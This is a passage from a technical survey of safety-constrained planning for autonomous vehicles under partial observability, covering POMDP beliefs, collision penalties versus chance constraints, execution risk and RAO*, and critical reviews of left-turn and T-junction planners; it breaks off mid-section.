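# Safety-constrained planning for autonomous vehicles under partial observability

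## The planning problem: hidden states, risk limits and repeated re-planning

Safety-constrained planning under partial observability means choosing a vehicle's actions so that the risk of a collision stays within a stated limit, even though its sensors miss some relevant information. The unprotected left turn is a standard example. In a country that drives on the right, a car waits to turn at a junction without a green arrow while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The waiting car can turn at once if the oncoming driver yields, but doing so may cause a crash if that driver keeps speed. Cameras and laser scanners measure the oncoming car's position and speed, but no sensor measures its driver's intentions.

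The planner controlling an autonomous car, called the ego vehicle, can fail by going too soon or by never going. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes simulated left turns across dense traffic in which one planner ended in deadlock because it could not determine whether the oncoming car would yield, and another waited unnecessarily. The paper's own planner makes probing moves and infers from the response how cooperative the other driver is. In 20 runs it had no collisions and one deadlock. Twenty runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, because a planner that crashed in one turn out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing all 20 without a collision.

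### Hidden states and beliefs

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a sequence of decisions in which the true state stays hidden and only noisy or partial observations arrive. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, survey its uses and give the standard definition. An early driving planner, which Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, tried out on a simulated T-junction without signals, shows what goes into each part:

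- A set of states. Each state holds the position, heading, speed and acceleration of every car, plus a hidden label for each other driver: constant speed or constant acceleration, which includes braking.
- A set of actions. The ego vehicle follows a fixed path and chooses among four accelerations: −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s².
- A set of observations. The sensors return the other cars' positions and speeds with typical errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s.
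- A transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the vehicle takes action a in state s.
- An observation model O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.
- A reward R(s, a), the number of points the vehicle gains or loses by taking action a in state s.

The definition also needs a starting belief, a horizon (how many steps the plan covers) and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

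The belief b is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / η

The sum uses the transition model to project the old belief forward. The factor O then reweights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by η, the total probability of that observation, makes the new values add up to one.

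In a simplified left-turn example with invented numbers, the other driver has two hidden states, "yields" and "keeps speed". The belief in yielding starts at 60%, and the driver switches intention with probability 10% per step. Before any new observation, the probability of yielding is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which leaves 0.42 for keeping speed. The sensors then register slight braking. A yielding driver produces that reading in 70% of steps, and a driver who keeps speed produces it in 10%, through sensor noise or a touch on the pedal. Multiplying gives 0.58 × 0.7 = 0.406 and 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.042, so η = 0.448 and the belief in yielding rises to 0.406 / 0.448, or 90.6%. A second braking reading would raise it to 97.1%. If the first reading had shown no braking, the belief would have fallen to 31.5%.

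A policy assigns an action to every belief. The best policy over t remaining steps has the value

V_t(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ η(o | b, a) V_{t−1}(b′) ]

where R(b, a) is the reward averaged over the belief. The sum runs over observations that have not arrived yet, and this is why looking first can be worth its delay. Lauri and colleagues illustrate the point with a textbook puzzle. An agent faces two doors, with a treasure worth 10 points behind one and a tiger costing 100 behind the other. Listening costs 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. At even odds, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, so listening is much the better action. Two agreeing sounds raise the belief to 97%, and opening the other door then pays 6.7 points on average. The chance of meeting the tiger is still 3%. For a car at a junction, waiting another half second plays the part of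 listening.

Traffic planning problems are too large to solve exactly. Even with only four actions and two possible observations per step, a 15-step plan has about 35 trillion branches. Bouton and colleagues instead sampled 2,000 simulated futures for each decision. Another shortcut, the QMDP heuristic, computes values as if all uncertainty vanished after the next action. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses it to plan in real time, choosing among nine two-second manoeuvres over an eight-second horizon. But Lauri and colleagues warn that QMDP is poorly suited to problems where success depends on gathering information.

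### Four ways to treat a collision

Nothing in the planning problem so far prevents the car from crashing. After the first braking reading, there is a 9.4% chance that the oncoming driver is keeping speed. Suppose that turning in front of such a driver would cause a crash one time in twenty. Turning now then has a collision risk of 0.094 × 0.05, or 0.47%. Waiting until the other car has passed has no collision risk but takes six seconds. Planners use four different rules to decide whether to turn or wait.

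| Treatment | Rule | Turning now, at 0.47% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Maximise expected reward, with λ points off for a collision | Allowed if the time saved is worth more than 0.0047 × λ |
| Expected-cost constraint | Keep the average accumulated cost at or below d | Depends on what the cost counts |
| Chance constraint | Keep the probability of a collision at or below Δ | Breaks a limit of 0.1%, meets a limit of 1% |
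| Constraint in every possible case | Allow no outcome with a collision | Breaks the constraint |

Early POMDP driving planners used a collision penalty. Suppose a planner loses 1 point for each second of waiting and 1,000 points for a collision. Turning now has an expected collision loss of 4.7 points but saves 6 points of waiting, so the planner turns. If the wait were only four seconds, it would wait. The break-even risk is the time saved, in seconds, divided by the collision penalty, so when a long stream of traffic means that turning now saves 20 seconds, the planner accepts a crash risk of up to 2%.

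The published settings imply a similar trade-off between delay and collision risk. Bouton and colleagues gave the planner 100 points for completing the turn and deducted 2,000 for a collision and about 5 for each action, taken every 0.25 seconds. A second of delay thus loses about 20 points. Ignoring discounting, saving that second offsets roughly one percentage point of extra collision probability. Raising the penalty per action shortened the crossing but increased collision risk. With settings they considered conservative, the planner crashed in 0.2% of 1,000 simulated left turns. A simple rule that waited for a 4.5-second gap had no crashes and took 0.4 seconds longer on average, but the comparison favors the rule because they had chosen its threshold to give zero collisions. They attribute the planner's crashes to prediction error, which averaged 2.15 m after 2.5 seconds. A chance constraint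 computed from the same predictions would have had the same error.

Later planners kept the penalty but changed its form. *PORCA* (2018), which plans among pedestrians whose destinations are hidden, deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v and 0.1 for each change of speed. *HyPlan* (2025) heavily penalises both collisions and near misses, and *Vec-QMDP* still uses a reward that trades safety against efficiency and comfort.

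A large enough penalty often works like a risk limit in a single situation, but it needs retuning whenever the stakes change. To keep the planner from accepting more than 0.1% risk, the penalty must be 6,000 when the time saved is six seconds, 20,000 when it is 20 seconds, and 60,000 when it is a minute. If the planner keeps the 60,000 setting in the six-second case, it will refuse any risk above 0.01%, which is ten times stricter than intended. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, criticise penalty models more generally for being too sensitive to the value chosen and yielding policies that take far too much risk or far too little. Pushing the penalty towards infinity does not help either. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves that, without discounting, the optimal policy then minimises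 the probability of failure. At a busy junction, that policy may be to stay at the line.

Experiments outside driving support this. In *Chance-Constrained POMDP Planning with Learned Neural Network Surrogates*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark in which an agent must work out its own position before heading for a goal. They ran a penalty planner with penalties from 10 to 1,000 and got a range of failure rates and returns. Their constrained planner, given a target failure rate of 1%, failed in 1% of 100 episodes and did better than the penalty planner at every setting. The standard error was also one percentage point, so the true failure rate may be further from the target. In *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022) found the same pattern with an expected-cost budget. Their method automates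 the retuning by raising the penalty weight during each search while the estimated cost exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise. They concede that the budget holds only in the limit of a long search, whereas a car has a fraction of a second per decision.

An expected-cost constraint separates safety from reward but limits only the average cost. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a driving planner, uses the common form, in which the expected sum of discounted costs over a run must not exceed a budget d. Such a budget does not necessarily determine how often something goes wrong. In one test by Jamgochian and colleagues, every step beyond a cliff edge costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. Ignoring discounting, a 10% chance of spending one step over the edge meets the budget, and so does a 1% chance of spending ten steps there.

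Expected cost equals collision probability when a collision costs 1, ends the episode and is not discounted. The total cost of a run is then 1 if a collision occurs and 0 if none does, so its average is 1 × P(collision) + 0 × P(no collision) = P(collision). A budget of 0.001 is then a risk limit of 0.1%. Khonji, Jasour and Williams build on this equivalence, defining risky states as ones after which no further action is possible, and conclude that any algorithm for expected-cost constraints can also handle chance constraints. The equivalence fails if the simulation continues after a crash, because three steps of overlap then count as three collisions. It also fails with discounting, because at a discount factor of 0.98, the value *HyPlan* applies to its rewards, a collision 50 steps ahead counts for only 0.36.

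A chance constraint limits the collision probability directly. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that an operator or policymaker can set such a limit in a meaningful way and use it to trade caution against performance. This seems right, and a penalty of "2,000 points" is harder to set meaningfully. However, the constraint gives no reason to prefer less risk below the limit, so a plan with a 0.099% collision probability that saves a tenth of a second beats a plan at 0.01%. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines the two ideas by using a penalty that resembles a limit, with a moderate penalty on collision probability below 5% and a very high fixed one above it.

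*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (2017) describes the strictest kind of constraint, which must always hold, not just on average. Applied literally to the left turn, such a constraint keeps the car waiting, because further readings that the other car is braking lower the probability that its driver will keep speed but never bring it to zero. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes guarding against every state of the other car that has non-zero probability, but adopts a chance constraint instead. A planner can also keep the strict constraint and treat fewer behaviours as possible, but the guarantee then holds only if the other driver's actual behaviour is among them.

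The penalty is appealing partly because it makes planning easier to compute than a constraint does. For a short fixed horizon, a search can solve an ordinary POMDP in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Khonji, Jasour and Williams proved that adding a cost or chance constraint makes the problem NP-hard, even with two steps and nothing hidden, which rules out an exact polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Their approximation respects the limit but gets slightly less reward. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints in fully observed problems without a fixed short horizon, but it lets the policy exceed the limit slightly.

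### Per-step and joint risk

A risk limit is hard to interpret unless it states the period it covers. Per-step risk is the probability of a collision at one time step, while joint risk is the probability of at least one collision over the whole horizon. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) uses "joint" differently. Its constraint covers all obstacles together but applies to each time step separately.

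Boole's inequality links the two. If C₁ to C_T are the events of a collision at steps 1 to T, then

P(C₁ or C₂ or … or C_T) ≤ P(C₁) + P(C₂) + … + P(C_T)

because the sum counts an outcome twice if it involves a collision at two of the steps. Consider a five-second plan with 50 steps and a limit of 0.1% on each. The inequality guarantees a joint risk of at most 5%. Independent steps would come close to that, at 4.9%. If instead every possible crash lasted through all 50 steps, the joint risk would be 0.1%. The per-step limit alone is compatible with anything in between.

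A planner that needs a joint limit of 0.1% can allot 0.002% to each of the 50 steps, and Boole's inequality then guarantees the total, whatever the dependence between steps. This is safe but often stricter than necessary, because the risks at neighbouring steps mostly come from the same potential crash. A tighter calculation works through the plan in order. If the risk now is p and the later risk is p′, the total is p + (1 − p)p′, so 2% now and 3% later make 4.94%. Moss and colleagues use this formula and assume independence. The formula is exact when p′ is the later risk given that no crash has happened yet. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived the corresponding quantity for POMDPs, called execution risk. It is the probability of at least one violation from the current belief under a given policy.

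### The receding-horizon loop

In receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, the planner plans a few seconds ahead, but the car carries out only the first action. The sensors then provide a new observation, Bayes' rule is used to update the belief, and the planner repeats the process with the horizon moved forward one step. Bouton and colleagues ran this cycle four times a second with a 3.75-second horizon.

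Each plan in the re-planning loop may be a policy, with branches such as "brake if the other car has not slowed", or a fixed sequence of actions. A fixed sequence takes less computation to find, but its computed risk includes crashes that the car would avoid by reacting to what it sees on the way. Lauri and colleagues note that re-planning with fixed sequences earns at least as much expected reward as carrying out the first sequence blindly, though no bound is known on how far it falls short of the best policy's expected reward. This guarantee does not cover risk.

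Suppose every plan has a joint risk limit of 0.1% and the car drives for ten minutes. At four plans a second, it makes 2,400 plans, each within the limit. If the car followed each plan to its end before making the next, it would use only 160 plans, and Boole's inequality would cap the risk of the whole drive at 16%. But the car follows only the first quarter-second of each plan. The limit guarantees only that the risk in that quarter-second is at most 0.1%. Adding this up over 2,400 plans gives 240%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The true risk may be tiny, since much of a plan's risk often lies in its later steps and the car re-plans before reaching them. When it re-plans, it may brake or it may postpone the same risk again.

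Re-planning can also change what a constraint means. Constrained POMDPs typically cap the expected cost from the starting belief. Feather, Rossi and colleagues (2023) showed that optimal policies under such a cap can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at every point the plan reaches. A planner that starts afresh may therefore drop a course it rated best a moment earlier, and the researchers found that this often makes online re-planning with these constraints ineffective. The car may even reach a point where no permitted plan exists, unless the design has recursive feasibility, meaning that a permitted plan now ensures another at the next step.

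The closed-loop risk is the probability of a violation over the whole drive, including all re-planning. Passengers and regulators care about this risk, but the planner computes and limits the risk of one plan at a time. For each of the following cases, the question is how much limiting the risk of every plan constrains the closed-loop risk.

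## An unprotected left turn planned under a 0.1% risk limit

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) presents a planner for a left turn across one oncoming car, whose driver either slows down to yield or keeps going. The planner minimises expected cost while keeping the probability of a near collision, from now until the planning horizon, at or below a limit Δ, set here to 0.1%. At each step the ego vehicle can stop or turn. Stopping has a higher cost than turning, so the planner turns as soon as it can do so within the limit.

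*Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Jasour and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier planner by the same group that gave every manoeuvre of the other cars a fixed probability. This works badly on an ordinary two-lane road. A slow car alone in the next lane will probably stay there, but a car closing in on a slower one ahead will probably pull out. Any single probability of a lane change makes the planner too cautious around the first car or lets it take too much risk around the second. The 2019 planner therefore re-estimates each driver's intention in every planning cycle.

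### Recognising a yielding driver

To recognise a manoeuvre, the planner needs a model of how people usually drive it. Several people drove the oncoming car 100 times in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. An algorithm stretched and compressed the recordings in time until matching moments lined up, then computed the mean position and the spread at each moment. The result for each manoeuvre is a probabilistic flow tube, a sequence of Gaussian distributions that describes the usual path and its normal variation.

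The planner takes the likelihoods for Bayes' rule from the tubes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yielding car covers 9 m in the first second of its approach and a car that keeps going covers 10 m, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A measured distance of 9.15 m is then about four times as likely if the driver is yielding. For each manoeuvre, the planner multiplies together the likelihoods of the last few positions and the manoeuvre's prior probability, starting from equal odds. The hidden state also includes a clock that records how far through the manoeuvre the driver is.

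From this belief, the recogniser predicts the other car's manoeuvres and positions over the next few seconds (4.8 in the left-turn test). The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the prediction, so Huang and colleagues round any discrete state's predicted probability down to zero if it is below 0.0001, which removes about 90% of the states.

The predictions become the POMDP's new transition model. A search algorithm called RAO* then finds a policy, the car carries out the policy's first action, and the cycle starts again. The planner in the group's 2018 conference paper could reuse its search tree from one cycle to the next, but the new planner mostly cannot, because a change in the belief about the other drivers changes the probabilities throughout the tree.

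### Execution risk

The predicted positions give a collision probability for each step, and the planner has to combine these into one number for a whole policy. That number is the policy's execution risk from the current belief b, written er(b). Let r(b) be the probability that b assigns to forbidden states. The vehicle stays safe if it is safe now and also stays safe later, so

1 − er(b) = (1 − r(b)) × P(safe later | safe now)

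What happens later depends on which observation o arrives after action a, because the policy may react to it. Averaging over the observations and rearranging gives

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σₒ P(o | safe now, a) · er(b′ₒ)

The execution risk er(b) is the immediate risk r(b) plus the probability of being safe now times the average execution risk of the successor beliefs b′ₒ. At the horizon there are no successors, so er(b) = r(b), and the calculation runs backwards from there. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2022) gives the same recursion for problems in which the vehicle can observe the full state.

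When states are hidden, the planner must compute successor beliefs from the safe part of the current belief, removing the forbidden states and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a turn takes two steps and there is a 10% chance that the oncoming driver keeps going. Such a driver hits the ego vehicle in the first step half the time and in the second step otherwise, so the true risk is 10%. The recursion starts with r(b) = 5%. If no crash has happened by then, the probability that the driver is one who keeps going falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%, and the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 10%. A planner that left the 10% belief unchanged after the first step would get 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%, because it would count some crashes twice.

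This correction adds computation. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that the risk calculation follows only the safe part of each belief, while the reward calculation follows all of it. The two therefore use different probabilities for the same future observations.

### How RAO* discards branches

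Santana and colleagues designed RAO* for planning under a chance constraint and demonstrated it on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents. The algorithm builds a tree of beliefs, in which each belief branches into the available actions and each action branches into the possible observations. RAO* repeatedly selects the policy that appears best in the tree so far, expands one of that policy's unexplored leaves, and updates the estimates above it.

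RAO* uses optimistic estimates of cost and risk for the parts of the plan it has not yet explored. Huang and colleagues estimate the remaining cost as the straight-line distance to the goal. The risk estimate must never exceed the true execution risk, so a simple choice is to count only the immediate risk r(b′) and treat everything after it as safe.

The pruning test follows from the recursion. If the execution risk at b must not exceed Δ, then the averaged risk of the successors must not exceed (Δ − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)). Writing Pⱼ for the probability of observation j and solving for one successor i gives

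er(b′ᵢ) ≤ [ (Δ − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σ_{j≠i} Pⱼ · er(b′ⱼ) ] / Pᵢ

Suppose the limit is 1%, the current risk is zero, and an action leads to one of two equally likely observations. If the risk after one observation is at least 0.4%, the risk after the other can be at most (1% − 0.5 × 0.4%) / 0.5 = 1.6%. If the optimistic estimate of that second risk is 3%, RAO* can discard the action without exploring further, because the true risk is at least that high. If the estimate is 1%, the action stays in the tree for now.

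### How long the car must watch

At the junction, this search determines how much evidence of yielding the planner needs before it may turn. The example assumes that turning in front of a driver who keeps going always causes a collision, that the driver is initially as likely to yield as not, and that every observation favours yielding by 4 to 1. After n observations, the odds of yielding are 4ⁿ to 1, so the risk of turning is 1 / (4ⁿ + 1).

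| Observations | Risk of turning now | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | wait | wait |
| 1 | 20% | wait | wait |
| 2 | 5.9% | wait | wait |
| 3 | 1.5% | wait | wait |
| 4 | 0.39% | turn | wait |
| 5 | 0.098% | turn | turn |

A limit ten times stricter requires one more observation here. In general, each tenfold tightening requires log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7, more observations, so a low limit adds few observations when the evidence is good. An observation that favours the opposite conclusion by 4 to 1 cancels one favourable observation, and the car then needs seven observations in all to meet the 0.1% limit. If turning in front of such a driver caused a crash only one time in twenty, three favourable observations would be enough.

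The planner applies the 0.1% limit to its belief at the moment of turning. A policy made before the first observation could meet the limit with four readings, because its risk would only have to stay within 0.1% on average over the possible futures.

### The simulator tests

Huang and colleagues ran each planner 1,000 times. In the left-turn test they compared theirs with three simpler ones. The conservative planner always assumes the other car is equally likely to yield or keep going. The risky planner assumes the other car is certain to slow down. The acceleration-based planner turns once the other car's deceleration passes a threshold. The lane-change test put three slower cars around the ego vehicle on a two-lane road. The times are averages over the collision-free runs only.

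| Test | Planner | Collision-free runs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Conservative | 100% | 9.60 s |
| Left turn | Risky | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Left turn | Acceleration-based | 82.1% | 8.87 s |
| Left turn | Intent recognition, Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s |
| Lane change | Conservative | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Lane change | Risky | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
| Lane change | Intent recognition, Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 24.67 s |
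| Lane change | Intent recognition, Δ = 1% | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

The new planner completed left turns about one second (10%) faster than the conservative one, with no collisions. The acceleration-based rule was slower and less safe. Its crashes happened when drivers slowed slightly and then carried on. Huang and colleagues give no value for its threshold, but a stricter one would presumably have prevented some crashes and made the car wait longer.

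The risky planner used the same RAO* search as the new planner but still crashed in 43.2% of left turns, because it assigned zero probability to the other driver continuing. It therefore computed zero risk for every turn, which satisfies any limit. The comparison is thus stronger evidence for the value of recognising intent than for the value of the chance constraint. The tests did not include a planner with the same intent recogniser and a collision penalty instead of the risk limit.

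The recogniser picked the right manoeuvre in 96.19% of left-turn cases and 98.5% of lane-change cases. Its predicted end positions were off by 2.02 m and 2.23 m on average. Most of the left-turn mistakes were the dangerous kind, in which the recogniser mistook a driver who kept going for one who was slowing down, because the driver's recorded positions lay close together for a while.

A turn takes 4.8 seconds, so the conservative planner waited 4.8 seconds on average and the new planner 3.8. If the other car yielded in half the trials and the new planner waited the full 4.8 seconds in the rest, it waited about 2.9 seconds before turning when the car yielded. A driver who has just begun to slow looks much like one who keeps going, so the early readings probably favour yielding by far less than 4 to 1.

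Huang and colleagues also varied the risk limit, Δ, in the left-turn test. At small values of Δ, the car never crashed but took longer. As Δ grew, the planner began to act on mistaken readings of intent, and at Δ = 1 it behaved essentially like the risky planner. They suggest that a user could set Δ to choose a driving style.

### Whether the tests support the 0.1% limit

A thousand runs without a failure are too few to confirm a limit of 0.1%. They show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Confirming 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 such runs. The evidence for the 1% limit is better, because two failures in 1,000 lane-change runs put the failure rate below about 0.63% at 95% confidence. But the published success rate is based only on collisions, while the constraint also covers near collisions, which may have been more common.

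The 0.1% limit on each plan also holds for the whole left-turn encounter, because waiting at the line adds no risk in this model and the car commits to the turn only once. Whatever the car has observed before it commits, its computed risk at that point is at most 0.1%. The average over all turns is therefore also at most 0.1%, provided that the belief is correct and the car completes the turn as planned. A lane-change run, by contrast, can contain several risky decisions, each with a risk of up to 0.1%, and those risks can add up.

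Whether the turn stays within the 0.1% risk limit depends mostly on the belief being correct, meaning that the planner's probabilities match real frequencies. This property is called calibration, and an accuracy of 96% does not establish it. Accuracy counts a guess as right if the correct manoeuvre had the higher probability, even at 51%. The planner turns only at 99.9%, so the relevant number is how often the driver kept going when the recogniser was that confident of yielding. Huang and colleagues describe such cases as very rare but publish no count.

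The resulting belief may be too confident. Multiplying the likelihoods of successive positions treats them as independent evidence, but a car that is 0.8 m behind the average now will probably still be behind it a fifth of a second later. The published algorithm may also count the same measurement more than once. In each cycle, it moves the observation window forward by one step, computes the likelihood of the whole window, and multiplies it by the previous belief, which already includes most of those observations.

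In the 4-to-1 example with a window of two readings, the first two readings would each have been counted twice by the third cycle and the third reading once, which makes five factors of four. The computed risk would be 0.098%, so the car would turn after three readings, at a true risk of 1.5%. Huang and colleagues' code may avoid this, for example by resetting the prior in every cycle, but they do not describe such a step.

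The states set to zero raise a similar problem. The cut-off of 0.0001 is a tenth of the 0.1% limit, so eleven discarded states just below it can have a combined probability above the limit. If some of them involve a collision, the computed execution risk is too low. Huang and colleagues do not say that they add the discarded probability back to the risk. In the 4-to-1 example, the probability that the driver will keep going falls below the cut-off after seven readings, and the computed risk of turning then becomes exactly zero. Counting all the discarded probability as collision risk would be a safe correction. The bound would then hold for the full model, though the car would wait longer.

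The tests also removed most other sources of error. The planner received the exact positions of all the cars, so only the drivers' intentions were hidden. In the left-turn test, the other car always made one of the two manoeuvres that the planner had learned. A real driver might do neither, for example by braking for a pedestrian and then speeding up again.

### When the search stops early

Even with a correct belief, RAO* can only guarantee the risk limit if it finishes its search. Every permitted action passes the pruning test, but so do some forbidden ones whose risk lies deeper in the tree. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the algorithm therefore has to check every surviving action again, which takes time. They propose a different constraint, which tests each future belief separately and under which any action that passes the pruning test is permitted. If RAO* does finish, their objection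 concerns only speed, because computed risks have by then replaced the optimistic estimates.

If the search stops early, the reported risk can be wrong. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. The search stops before examining one reachable state and counts that state's risk as zero. It therefore estimates the risk of its chosen policy at 1/4, but the true risk is 3/4, which exceeds the limit.

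A car's planner could easily run out of time. Huang and colleagues allow 0.2 seconds for planning so that the car can re-plan five times a second. With three other cars and a horizon of two steps, the lane-change planner needed about 0.191 seconds, which leaves about nine milliseconds to spare. Their published loop has no fallback for a search that misses the deadline.

Other algorithms avoid the problem by estimating risk conservatively. Chatterjee and colleagues start from an upper bound of 1 on the risk and lower it only as simulations find enough acceptable outcomes. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) tests each possible history separately against a condition that is sufficient for the whole policy to meet the limit. It lost a few percent of the reward on average and ran more than ten times faster than heuristic search on large problems. It solved one problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states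 in three minutes. But it assumes that the vehicle observes the full state, and three minutes is 900 times the car's planning time.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues) replaces hand-made estimates with neural networks that learn the value of a belief and its probability of failure, which avoids the work of designing a heuristic. The learned estimates can be too high or too low, so they do not by themselves give an upper bound on the risk.

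Researchers also disagree about whether a completed RAO* search finds the best policy. Santana and colleagues describe its policies as optimal among deterministic ones. In *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Khonji and colleagues say that this is not always true and that there is no known bound on how far the policies fall short of the optimum. In *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, Khonji and colleagues also say that RAO* can report that no permitted policy exists when one does.

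The latter paper also describes how a planner can run out of permitted actions when the most rewarding early actions use up the whole risk budget before the planning horizon ends. An underwater glider in that position can float to the surface, but a car halfway across a junction has no equivalent fallback.

### Why the horizon is only two steps

The short horizon reflects the difficulty of the problem as well as the choice of algorithm. Khonji and colleagues used the knapsack problem to prove that planning even two steps is NP-hard. In the knapsack problem, the task is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Similarly, suppose chance will bring the car into one of several situations, and in each it can take a gap or wait. Taking a gap saves some time but adds some risk to the policy's total. The planner has to pick the set of gaps that saves the most time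 without exceeding the risk limit Δ.

Judging each gap separately can miss the best combination. Suppose the risk limit is 0.1%, and taking one gap adds 0.06% of risk and saves an expected 7 seconds, while two others each add 0.05% and save 5 seconds. The first gap saves the most time of the three, and the most per unit of risk, but taking it with either of the others would exceed the limit. The best choice is to take the other two, which saves an expected 10 seconds.

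Allowing random choices makes the problem easier when the state is fully observable. Ayton and Williams note that polynomial-time methods then exist, whereas finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy can also do arbitrarily worse than a randomized one. If turning carries a 0.2% risk, a deterministic planner with a 0.1% limit has to wait, but a planner that turns with probability one half meets the limit on average. This would be a poor rule for a car that re-plans five times a second. If the car made a new random choice in every cycle, it would turn within one second in 97% of cases, and the total risk would be close to 0.2%.

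Hidden states also make planning harder as the horizon grows. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) cites the result that finding the best history-dependent policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP. Restricting the planner to stationary policies, which do not change with time, does not help much. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that even approximating the best stationary policy is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

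Khonji gives a polynomial-time approximation that respects the risk limit, but it requires full observation and works only when few states at any time can lead to the same future states. With hidden states, the methods that Khonji reviews must enumerate possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. For the general chance-constrained problem with full observation, McMahan proved that the approximation method's small excess over the risk limit is the best attainable guarantee unless P = NP.

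In the timing test, each of the three other cars could choose among three manoeuvres, which makes 27 combinations per step. The ego vehicle had two actions, so each further step multiplies the size of the tree by up to 54 before pruning. If planning time grew at the same rate, a third step would raise it from 0.191 seconds to about 10 seconds.

Huang and colleagues concede that planning only two steps ahead is not ideal but argue that frequent re-planning lets the car react to risks further ahead. Ayton and Williams are more sceptical of shortened horizons in general, because the risk bound covers only the planned steps and there is no guarantee that a permitted action will exist afterwards. This matters little at the junction, because the car can stay at the line. In a lane change, however, a plan that is safe for two steps can leave the car beside one vehicle and closing on another, where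 every available action may exceed the risk limit.

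## A T-junction crossed by combining a POMDP with trajectory optimisation

The search by Huang and colleagues was limited to two steps ahead, and at each step of the left turn their car could only stop or turn. Zhou, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Multi-Policy Behavior Estimation and Receding-Horizon Trajectory Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, plan 50 steps ahead and let the car use any steering and acceleration within its limits. They can do this because they use a POMDP solver only to predict what the other drivers will do, and a numerical optimiser to plan the ego vehicle's path around those predictions. They test the method on a left turn at a T-junction among four other cars, each of which may go straight, turn or stop.

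The design has two weaknesses. The optimiser's chance constraint, as printed, limits a probability density instead of a probability. The car also plans a single trajectory instead of a policy that reacts to later observations.

### Predicting the other drivers

For each intention, the planner assumes that the other car follows a known path along the road, so only its speed has to be predicted. Zhou and colleagues predict the speed by solving a POMDP from the other driver's side. The driver can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² or keep speed. The reward function gives the driver up to 50 points per step for being near the destination, and subtracts 1 for accelerating or braking and 100 for a collision with the ego vehicle. The DESPOT solver searches 100 sampled futures for the actions that earn the driver the most points, and the planner uses those actions as its prediction. Four copies of the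 solver run in parallel, one for each car.

The prediction therefore assumes that other drivers avoid crashes when they can. If a driver would hit the ego vehicle by keeping speed, the solver predicts braking, because the penalty for a little braking is far smaller than the 100-point penalty for a collision. This helps in dense, slow traffic, where a planner that ignores cooperation may classify every path as unsafe and stay still when a human driver would pull in. The assumption is less helpful when the other driver is distracted, for example by a phone.

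The search covers one second, in ten steps of 0.1 seconds, but the ego vehicle's plan covers five seconds. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how the predicted speeds continue after the first second.

A separate process uses a particle filter to estimate how likely each intention is. The filter represents the belief by a set of samples, called particles, each with one possible intention for the other car. When the other car's new position comes in, the filter uses Bayes' rule to favour the particles whose intention fits it best. The weight of an intention is its share of the particles, so if 630 out of 1,000 particles have the intention "turn", turning has a weight of 63%.

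### Planning around uncertainty ellipses

The planner now has up to three predicted positions for each car at each step. It turns each position into a Gaussian distribution, because the car may end up somewhat ahead of the predicted point or to one side. It then adds the Gaussians in proportion to their weights:

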